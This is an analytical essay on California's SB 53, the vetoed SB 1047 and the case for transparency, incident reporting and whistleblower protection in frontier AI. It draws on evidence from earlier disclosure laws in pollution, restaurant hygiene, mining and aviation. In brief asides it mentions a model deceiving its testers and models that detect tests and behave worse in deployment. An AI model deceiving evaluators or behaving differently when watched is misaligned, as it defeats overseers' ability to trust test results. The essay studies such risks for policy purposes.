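# Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in frontier AI law: why two different camps backed them, and whether they work

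## Two reasons to want disclosure from AI companies

AI disclosure rules require companies to release information about their systems and how they manage the dangers, but do not set how safe those systems must be. The recent rules apply to the small number of companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI, according to Lawfare. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of similar models. Rules of this kind use three measures: transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

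A transparency rule makes a company publish documents about its models and its safety work. Anthropic (2025) gives the example of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company evaluates and reduces risks as its models grow more capable. An incident reporting rule makes a company notify an authority when something goes wrong. For instance, a developer might have a fixed number of days to tell a state office that a model had deceived its testers.

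Whistleblower protection bars a company from silencing or punishing employees who raise concerns. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he declined to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. The requirements in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* would forbid retaliation against employees who speak up, as well as company policies that stop staff from telling the government about significant risks to the public. California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a new law could also protect those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

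### Who knows what about frontier AI

A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how they behaved in testing and which safeguards failed, while regulators, customers and journalists mostly know what the developer chose to tell them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described this gap in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

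*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites figures for the same gap. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. They averaged 31% for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for information on what their models do once people are using them.

All of this applies outside AI too. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, observe that manufacturers and public agencies always know some things about their products that outsiders don't, and always have strong reasons to keep them confidential. Reporters and competitors can investigate, but only a government can compel disclosure and impose a common format and timetable. Governments also need the information themselves. Bommasani and colleagues list three uses for it: buying AI systems, designing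 policy and deciding where to direct limited enforcement effort.

People who agree on all of that can still want disclosure for different reasons. Accountability-minded people judge a rule by whether a company must explain its conduct to someone who can question and judge it and impose consequences, while outcome-minded people look at whether the rule makes harm, especially catastrophic harm, less likely or less severe.

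### Disclosure as answering for one's conduct

Almost everyone approves of accountability, but few people define it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

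Some scholars would leave out the last element, the possibility of consequences. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information, even if no one ever imposes any consequences. He interprets consequences broadly to include bad publicity and exposure by an ombudsman, who often cannot punish anyone but can leave parliament to act on the failure.

Publication alone does not meet this definition. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite that "is not enough", because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A safety document on a company's website is addressed to the general public, so nobody in particular has the job of reading it and asking the company questions.

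People can want accountability for reasons other than reducing harm. Bovens finds three main reasons in the literature: it gives citizens control over those who govern them, it checks concentrations of power, and it helps institutions learn. He adds that it can sustain legitimacy and, after a disaster, give victims a place to voice their grievances. Only the argument from learning is mainly about better results. If a company released a model against the advice of its own testers and nothing bad happened, an accountability-minded critic would still want an explanation, because the company risked the safety of people who had no say.

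This reasoning was developed for public bodies, and part of it applies poorly to companies. Voters delegate power to a parliament, which delegates it to ministers and agencies, and each is accountable to whoever gave it that power, but voters delegated nothing to OpenAI. The argument about checking power applies better, since it depends much more on how much power an organisation has than on where the power came from. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relies on a similar argument when it says that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold their companies accountable to the public. Anyone who thinks of AI developers as ordinary manufacturers will find this half of the case for disclosure weaker.

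Four questions turn the view into a test for any law:

1. Must the company explain and justify what it did, or can it publish whatever it likes?
2. Does a particular body receive the account, and can that body ask follow-up questions?
3. Can it pass judgement on the company's conduct?
4. Might the company then face consequences, formal or informal?

### Disclosure as a way to prevent harm

Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal", and the end they have in mind there is accountability. People focused on outcomes treat accountability as a means too, so they need a plausible explanation of how publishing a fact leads to a safer product.

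Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as an "action cycle" with six parts: a disclosure rule, the new information it produces, users' assessment of that information, users' action, the discloser's assessment of that action, and the discloser's response. Their simplest case is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. From 1997, restaurants there had to display in their window a grade of A, B or C based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners moved towards restaurants with better grades, revenue fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

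Disclosure failed in the same way in hospitals. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and urged public disclosure of serious errors. Fung and colleagues reviewed the resulting state systems in 2004 and judged them ineffective. Distinguishing an error from an unavoidable bad result required expert investigation. Most patients ignored the report cards and kept asking their doctors and relatives. Accurate reporting was also very hard to enforce, because few people are usually present when an error happens.

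Their distinction between effects and effectiveness matters for AI. If a nutrition label leads a shopper to pick biscuits that are low in calories but full of saturated fat, it has had an effect, but it hasn't served its purpose of reducing heart disease. Similarly, a disclosure law has an effect but isn't effective if a developer responds by writing longer safety documents while training and releasing its models exactly as before. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) conclude in the journal version of the work, *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies*, that the most important condition for success is that the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both users and disclosers.

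Diners can go to another restaurant, but workers mostly could not leave a hazardous workplace, which Fung and colleagues cite as one reason why labels on dangerous workplace substances had little impact. Members of the public facing a catastrophic AI risk are more like the workers. Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of society-wide effects once AI is in wide use, and a catastrophe would also harm the customers of the more careful company. Consumer choice therefore puts little pressure on AI companies to reduce such risks. If disclosure is to change what the companies do, the pressure will probably have to come from regulators, legislators, investors or the companies' own staff.

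Incident reports fit the cycle least well because they may go no further than a government office. They resemble an older practice, which Fung and colleagues contrast with public transparency, where officials collect facts from industry to write and enforce standards. Such reports do little good unless officials have the staff to understand them and the power to act on them.

Disclosure rules can also change companies' behavior before anything is published. US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases became public. An AI developer might likewise drop an embarrassing practice before it has to describe it, and Bovens expects public bodies to act early in the same way when they await a bad review. This makes it harder to judge whether disclosure works, since some of the benefit could come before publication, where outsiders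 cannot see it.

Disclosure also has costs, and support for it is weakening in other fields. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. It also proposed rescinding climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier. A law professor's post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) attributes at least some of the backlash to misconceptions about what disclosure does and what it costs.

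The outcome test also comes down to four questions:

1. Does the law bring out facts about the danger that outsiders lacked?
2. Do those facts reach someone who can act on them, in time and in a usable form?
3. Does that person act in a way that the company notices, or does the company expect as much?
4. Does the company then do something that makes serious harm less likely or less severe?

A law can hold companies accountable without preventing harm, or the reverse. A public inquiry after a disaster could establish full accountability but come too late for the victims. A confidential channel for developers to warn each other of a dangerous flaw might prevent a disaster without holding anyone accountable. Early judgements of the AI laws depended on which of these goals the critic had in mind. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, judged SB 53 and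 a similar New York bill "too weak to move the needle nontrivially", but added that experts the author trusted were more hopeful. That judgement is about outcomes and leaves open whether the bills would make companies accountable.

### Why people with different reasons back the same rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people settle on a rule without settling the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes two kinds. People may agree on an abstraction such as freedom of speech while disagreeing about what it requires, or they may agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about the principle behind it. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that agreements on particular outcomes matter in democratic discussion generally,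 well beyond the courts.

Stix and Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They recommended such agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. They wanted to unite researchers focused on near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, with those focused on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. The joint projects they proposed included limits on military AI, action against AI-enabled disinformation, and transparency about who operates tools that manipulate people.

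That division is about when the harm comes, so it does not exactly match the one between accountability and outcomes. Someone who worries about biased hiring software may care only about reducing the bias. But the mechanism is the same, and disclosure laws suit it well. Committee staff in the California State Assembly described SB 53 as treating transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability", a description that includes both sides' reasons.

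Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement can break without warning when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement. It is also a stopgap, and striking it too early may cut short a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. They thought the worst kind was an agreement on a principle too vague to lead to any action. "Transparency" could easily be such a principle. It becomes a policy only when a law specifies what companies must disclose and to whom, and choosing who receives the disclosures could strain the alliance. Accountability-minded people have reason to want a public record, while outcome-minded people might accept confidential reports if secrecy made companies more candid.

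The two camps are loose tendencies, and many people hold both views and use whichever suits the argument at hand. Stix and Maas call the split "fuzzy" and suspect that people overstate it. Maas was working at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk while a law faculty in Copenhagen funded his doctorate. The lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI work on the risks of advanced AI. Reviewers of the draft by Bommasani and colleagues included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe, and the constitutional scholar Lawrence Lessig.

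The economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission in 1983, offers a less flattering explanation. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* starts from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. He argued that industry generally wants protection from competitors and from technological change, and that a well-made regulation can provide it while the public sees only the moral purpose. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

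*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help to write it, and so "convert public fears into private moats". Anthropic may be an example, since it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 even though the bill would regulate it. The company acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law requires little change from a company that already follows these practices, and it stops rivals from doing less.

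Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups and smaller companies, which fits the theory poorly because bootleggers gain when a rule burdens their competitors. Any private advantage would have to come from another source, such as holding large rivals to the same practices or heading off a stricter law. Even a private advantage would not prove bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry can capture its regulators without any corruption, and a company may sincerely believe in a rule that happens to suit it. Whether the company later supports a rule that disadvantages it would be better evidence of its motives than an endorsement.

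Sunstein's idea explains how two kinds of advocate could support the same bill, and Yandle's explains how a regulated company could join them, so both may apply to the same law. Yandle also saw regulators as a party to these bargains. They like simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave officials fewer decisions to get wrong. A duty to disclose appeals to a government with little expertise in AI for the same reason, since no official has to decide how safe a model must be.

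## What earlier disclosure and incident-reporting laws achieved

Governments used disclosure rules in other industries for decades before applying them to AI, and researchers who tested several of those rules found mixed results. The evidence for two of the most admired examples, on toxic pollution and restaurant hygiene, looks weaker since other researchers rechecked it. Disclosure seems to have achieved more when regulators or investors used the information than when it relied on the public.

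### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of pollution from US factories. Congress created it in 1986, after disasters such as the chemical leak at Bhopal in India. Manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees must report their releases of each listed substance that they make or use above a threshold amount, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law sets no limit on the releases. Over the first eleven years the reported total fell by about 43%, and the Clinton administration attributed much of the decline to the database.

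It is hard to tell how much credit the law deserves. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare the trends before and after it. The figures also come from the polluters themselves. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) called them "riddled with errors", and some plants reported totals smaller than the sum of the individual amounts.

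Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. They also tested the reported figures against Benford's law, which says that in many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that the plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

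Errors in public data can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody uses the data. ProPublica once sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. The alarming figures turned out to be false, but they had been on the EPA's website without prompting public outcry or enforcement.

If disclosure did reduce pollution, the pressure may have come from shareholders. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995), an event study, compared companies' share prices on the day the data were first released, in June 1989, with the prices that the wider market's movements would predict. Companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industry.

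Bui found that studies of this kind had wrongly treated each company's share price as a separate piece of evidence. The EPA published every company's data on the same day, so one unrelated piece of news could have moved all the prices together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect of publication on oil companies' share prices. Investors may respond differently in other industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that investors penalised chemical companies for increases in emissions without rewarding decreases, and rewarded electric utilities for decreases without penalising increases.

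Even a real fall in share price may have little to do with reputation. Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, reviewed the field in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) and cited several studies in which bad environmental news lowered share prices by no more than the expected fines and clean-up costs. A disclosure rule without fines or clean-up costs behind it might therefore not worry investors much.

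People living near the plants could also have applied pressure. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2002) tracked Massachusetts house prices by zip code from 1987 to 1992. Prices did not respond significantly to the first release of data or to later falls in pollution, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a price increase of more than 0.5% from a large reduction.

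Later researchers, some of whom looked at homes much closer to the plants, found that prices did fall when plants were newly listed. In 2000 the EPA published the first figures from several heavily polluting, previously exempt industries. Sanders found that median house prices in the affected areas then fell by 2–3%, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found an immediate fall within a few miles of the most toxic plants. Mastromonaco (2015), in *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?*, studied existing plants that entered the database from 2001 under a stricter reporting rule for lead, and found that prices within about a mile of them fell by up to 11%.

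Falling house prices hurt the neighbours much more than the polluter. Bui and Mayer point out that a company might even benefit, because land for a future expansion would cost less. The information affected buyers, but that alone gave the plant no reason to pollute less.

Bui's refinery data suggest that state regulators were the most important users of the disclosures. Refineries became cleaner without switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. In states that only added reporting requirements or support for companies that had to report, refineries were no cleaner than those under the federal rule alone. Other states set numerical targets for cutting toxic releases. Bui estimated that moving an average refinery from a state with only the federal rule to one with a target would cut its toxic releases per unit of output by 86%. Ordinary limits on other air pollutants also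 explained part of the improvement. Publishing the data may have helped persuade states to adopt targets, but this evidence suggests that the targets reduced releases more than publication did.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The Los Angeles restaurant grades that illustrate the action cycle became the standard example of successful disclosure because of one study. The county passed its grading rule in December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined the county's restaurant inspections from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

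Jin and Leslie found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score, but afterward a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Because inspectors might simply have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and found that the grades had cut them by 20%.

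Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the 20% illness figure in 61% of the local debates it identified. The three researchers had believed the figure themselves, and spent three years working on food safety, including a randomised trial of grading around Seattle, before they re-examined it.

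Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994. Admissions were therefore already falling in Los Angeles and the surrounding counties when restaurant grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent benefit. The effect disappeared once they compared Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours and allowed foodborne and other digestive illnesses to follow different trends.

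In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because the benefit would have had to reach ten counties within the first three months of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a grade. They offered a better explanation, that admissions fell because the outbreak ended. Investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch.

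Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so diners may well have preferred restaurants with better grades. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that inspectors had not just become more lenient, so the rise in scores is harder to interpret without it. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a more encouraging study from New York City, where salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. Like the Los Angeles study, it assumes that the areas it compares would otherwise have followed the same trend.

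### Expert readers

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure rules usually fail. For a rule to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. A failure at any step spoils the result. People also receive so many notices about loans, medicines, privacy and other matters that they cannot study more than a few. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure looks inexpensive and provokes little opposition. According to Ho and colleagues, even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification", although they later doubted the 20% figure.

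Their argument is strongest where ordinary people must use the disclosure to make a decision. The usual reply is that most people don't need to read disclosures if experts read them on their behalf, as financial analysts do with company accounts. Mine safety offers some evidence for this reply. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in those reports. The mine-safety regulator already published the same records on its website, so the law mostly brought public information to investors' attention.

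*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, which is consistent with the mines taking more care. Share prices and mutual funds reacted in ways that suggested investors had become more aware of safety. However, some of the improvement may have come from the attention that followed an explosion at a listed company's West Virginia mine, which killed 29 miners a few months before the law passed.

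Experts also need data in a form they can use. Cohen reported that securities analysts had little use for environmental disclosures in 2001 because the format did not let them evaluate companies accurately. Publishing a measure can also encourage companies to manipulate it. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI developer that had to publish results from dangerous-capability tests might similarly choose tests that its models were likely to pass.

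### Reporting accidents and near misses

Incident reporting, unlike a public grade, is useful mainly because it lets others learn about a danger before it hurts them. This is why aviation puts so much effort into collecting reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same high ground after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

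The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

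The system has collected an enormous number of reports, but its effect on safety is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about a hazard may mean only that pilots have become more willing to mention it.

Aviation takes a similar approach to formal investigations. Under Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization's investigation standard, the sole purpose of an inquiry is to prevent future accidents, and separate proceedings deal with blame and liability. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that Annex 13 requires investigators to examine near misses in the same way.

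The FAA gets information by granting immunity from punishment, which is uncomfortable for people who care most about accountability. People who care most about outcomes can accept this more easily if it prevents crashes. The immunity mostly helps individual pilots, who have little control over how an airline runs. Offering the same deal to an AI company would concede more, because the company decides which safeguards to build and when to release a model.

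*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the cases of harm that doctors identified by reviewing Medicare patients' records. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event was something they should report. The inspector general could measure this gap only because the patients' records provided an independent account of what had happened.

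Making reports compulsory does not ensure that people file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, and conclude that reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or when the law gives people who report some protection. They also recommend starting with a narrow list of events, since some earlier systems collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. Someone also has to read the reports, and the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident-reporting scheme is estimated to cost the agency billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be far larger.

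The definition of an incident matters as much as the duty to report it. The World Health Organization requires countries to notify it of a single case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to count small computer failures with the same cause together, so a series of minor problems can trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has happened, and assess each event separately. They tested their own framework on ten incidents and found that grouping related cases caught harms that would have looked too small individually.

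### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The successes shared four features but relied on them to different degrees. Outsiders could compare the data, capable people or organisations used it, people who reported problems were protected, and poor performance had consequences. Public disclosure depended most on comparable data and consequences for poor performance, while aviation reporting relied mainly on protection for people who reported problems and on a capable organisation receiving the reports.

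Frontier AI companies' disclosures are hard to compare. A pound of lead is the same at every factory, but AI companies use different tests and describe their safeguards in their own terms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that inconsistent definitions also make it difficult to compare incidents or learn from them as a group. Outsiders have no equivalent of the EPA's air monitors, so they have to take much of what a company reports on trust unless independent testers get access to the models.

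Frontier AI disclosure has the advantage of involving only a few companies, so a small team of specialists could read everything they publish. Nobody could have read every report from the roughly 23,000 facilities that filed with the Toxics Release Inventory in 1993. AI companies can also read one another's documents. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched competitors' disclosures closely to see who was ahead and who was behind. If disclosure changes AI companies without help from government, this kind of comparison is a likely mechanism.

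Readers of AI reports would have to work quickly. The EPA took up to 18 months to publish its data, and an AI report that old would often describe a model the company had already replaced. Confidentiality is harder to resolve. One company official told Cohen that he had used only public environmental records to reconstruct his own firm's production process to within a few percentage points. AI companies can similarly argue for giving sensitive details to a regulator rather than publishing them.

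People who report problems are harder to protect in a small industry. NASA can disguise a pilot by removing a few details, because thousands of others could have filed the same report. An account of strange behaviour in an unreleased frontier model could come from only a few companies, and perhaps only one team. Anonymity therefore protects AI employees much less, so they depend more on laws against retaliation. Automated monitoring will not remove the need to protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

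Disclosure has the weakest consequences for companies when the potential harm is largest. Investors have reason to care about a mine's safety record because accidents and violations cost the company money. But shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so a company's share price cannot fully reflect the risk of a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth. Customers have little leverage over such risks either, so the pressure has to come from regulators and legislators. Bui's study of refineries suggests that officials get better results when they set a target as well as asking for data.

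Laws meant to prevent rare harms are also hard to evaluate. When Ho and colleagues planned their trial near Seattle, they realised that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much for them to reliably detect even a 20% fall. AI catastrophes would be far rarer than food poisoning, so comparing outcomes could not show within a few years that a disclosure law had made one less likely. Near misses are the obvious substitute, since they happen more often and reveal some of the same weaknesses. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

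## From a vetoed safety bill to a disclosure law, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature that would have required frontier AI developers to prevent catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to explain how they try to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

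### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost over $100 million and took about 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if another company had spent $10 million or more on the changes, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The bill mainly aimed to stop models from causing "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to a legislative staff summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, reasonable measures against critical harm and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could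 cause or enable such harm and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the bill covered. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, its developer could have paid a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

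SB 1047 had disclosure rules too. Developers would have had to publish redacted safety records, the Attorney General could have demanded the full versions, and employees could have reported violations to the state. But the bill also directly required developers to keep the risk reasonably low, so it didn't depend on disclosure to make models safer.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill, which Gluck notes would have made developers liable in some form for harm their models caused. But Crouse (2024), in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, reported both support and criticism from AI companies and researchers.

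Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. In his view, the bill also ignored how people used a model, so it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as well as to high-risk uses. Finally, it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

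The complaints about small models and basic functions share a reasonable criticism, that size is a poor guide to danger. This is hard to fix in a law that applies before training starts. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out the following June, a developer can estimate in advance how much computing power training will take, but can only test a model's capabilities once it exists.

Newsom was open to regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

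### The case for transparency

Policy analyst Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, disagreed about regulation but soon proposed a narrower approach together. Their *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published in TIME on 15 October 2024, would have placed a few transparency and whistleblower protection requirements on frontier developers. They later discussed the proposal and the value of working across political lines on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

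This is the kind of agreement Sunstein described, in which people back a practice without settling the principle behind it. Someone wary of regulation can accept a disclosure rule because it leaves developers free to decide how to build their models, and someone who fears a catastrophe can accept it because it might give an early warning. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* later listed both men and Yoshua Bengio as part of a growing coalition for transparency.

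Newsom's experts reached a similar position. Their leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. On 17 June they released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which did not endorse any particular bill.

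The report's central problem is the "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues took from an international scientific report led by Bengio. If governments act before they have good evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait, AI may improve suddenly and leave them no time to prepare. The evidence was already firm for scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. It was growing but inconclusive for AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within months.

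They proposed that the state adopt policies that produce evidence. If companies have to publish their risk assessments and report incidents, legislators can use what they learn to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. Disclosure therefore appeals even to people who disagree about the danger. The law costs companies little if the risk is small, since they already produce much of the information for their own use, and it lets the state find out sooner if the risk is large.

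Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that governments can engage in "transparency washing", requiring disclosure but changing nothing else. They recommended publishing information with a concrete plan for using it, but did not specify what evidence should lead to stricter rules. They also noted new signs that models could often detect when they were being tested, so a company could honestly publish reassuring results for a model that would behave worse in use.

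Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco and oil industries to show why the public should not rely on companies' own accounts. Tobacco companies' private research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Some commenters on the draft objected to the comparison because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from both cases that outsiders need a way to check what a company discloses, though they did not claim that AI companies had the same motives.

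Bommasani and colleagues used the slogan "trust but verify". They reasoned that developers know their own models best, so the state should draw on their expertise and have them publish what they know, which independent people should then check. They wanted companies to disclose how they obtain training data, manage risks, secure their models and test them before release, and how customers use the models afterwards.

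Bommasani and colleagues favoured checks by outside researchers, who are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and do not depend on the company for money. Many companies' terms of service effectively prohibited this work, and a researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a "safe harbor" to protect researchers who do this work. Bommasani and colleagues supported the idea, which resembles existing protections for people who test computer security.

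Whistleblowers provide another check because they can reveal what a company chose not to publish. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report a serious risk even when the company has broken no law, such as when it releases a model without following its own safety policy. They thought covering contractors too would strengthen accountability but cost companies more, and they left the choice to legislators.

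Incident reporting, which they call adverse-event reporting, would reveal problems that appear only after a model's release. They proposed making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, so that the state would also learn of harms that developers missed. The office receiving the reports would pass them to agencies with relevant powers, some of which could act under existing law. They suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary of the results.

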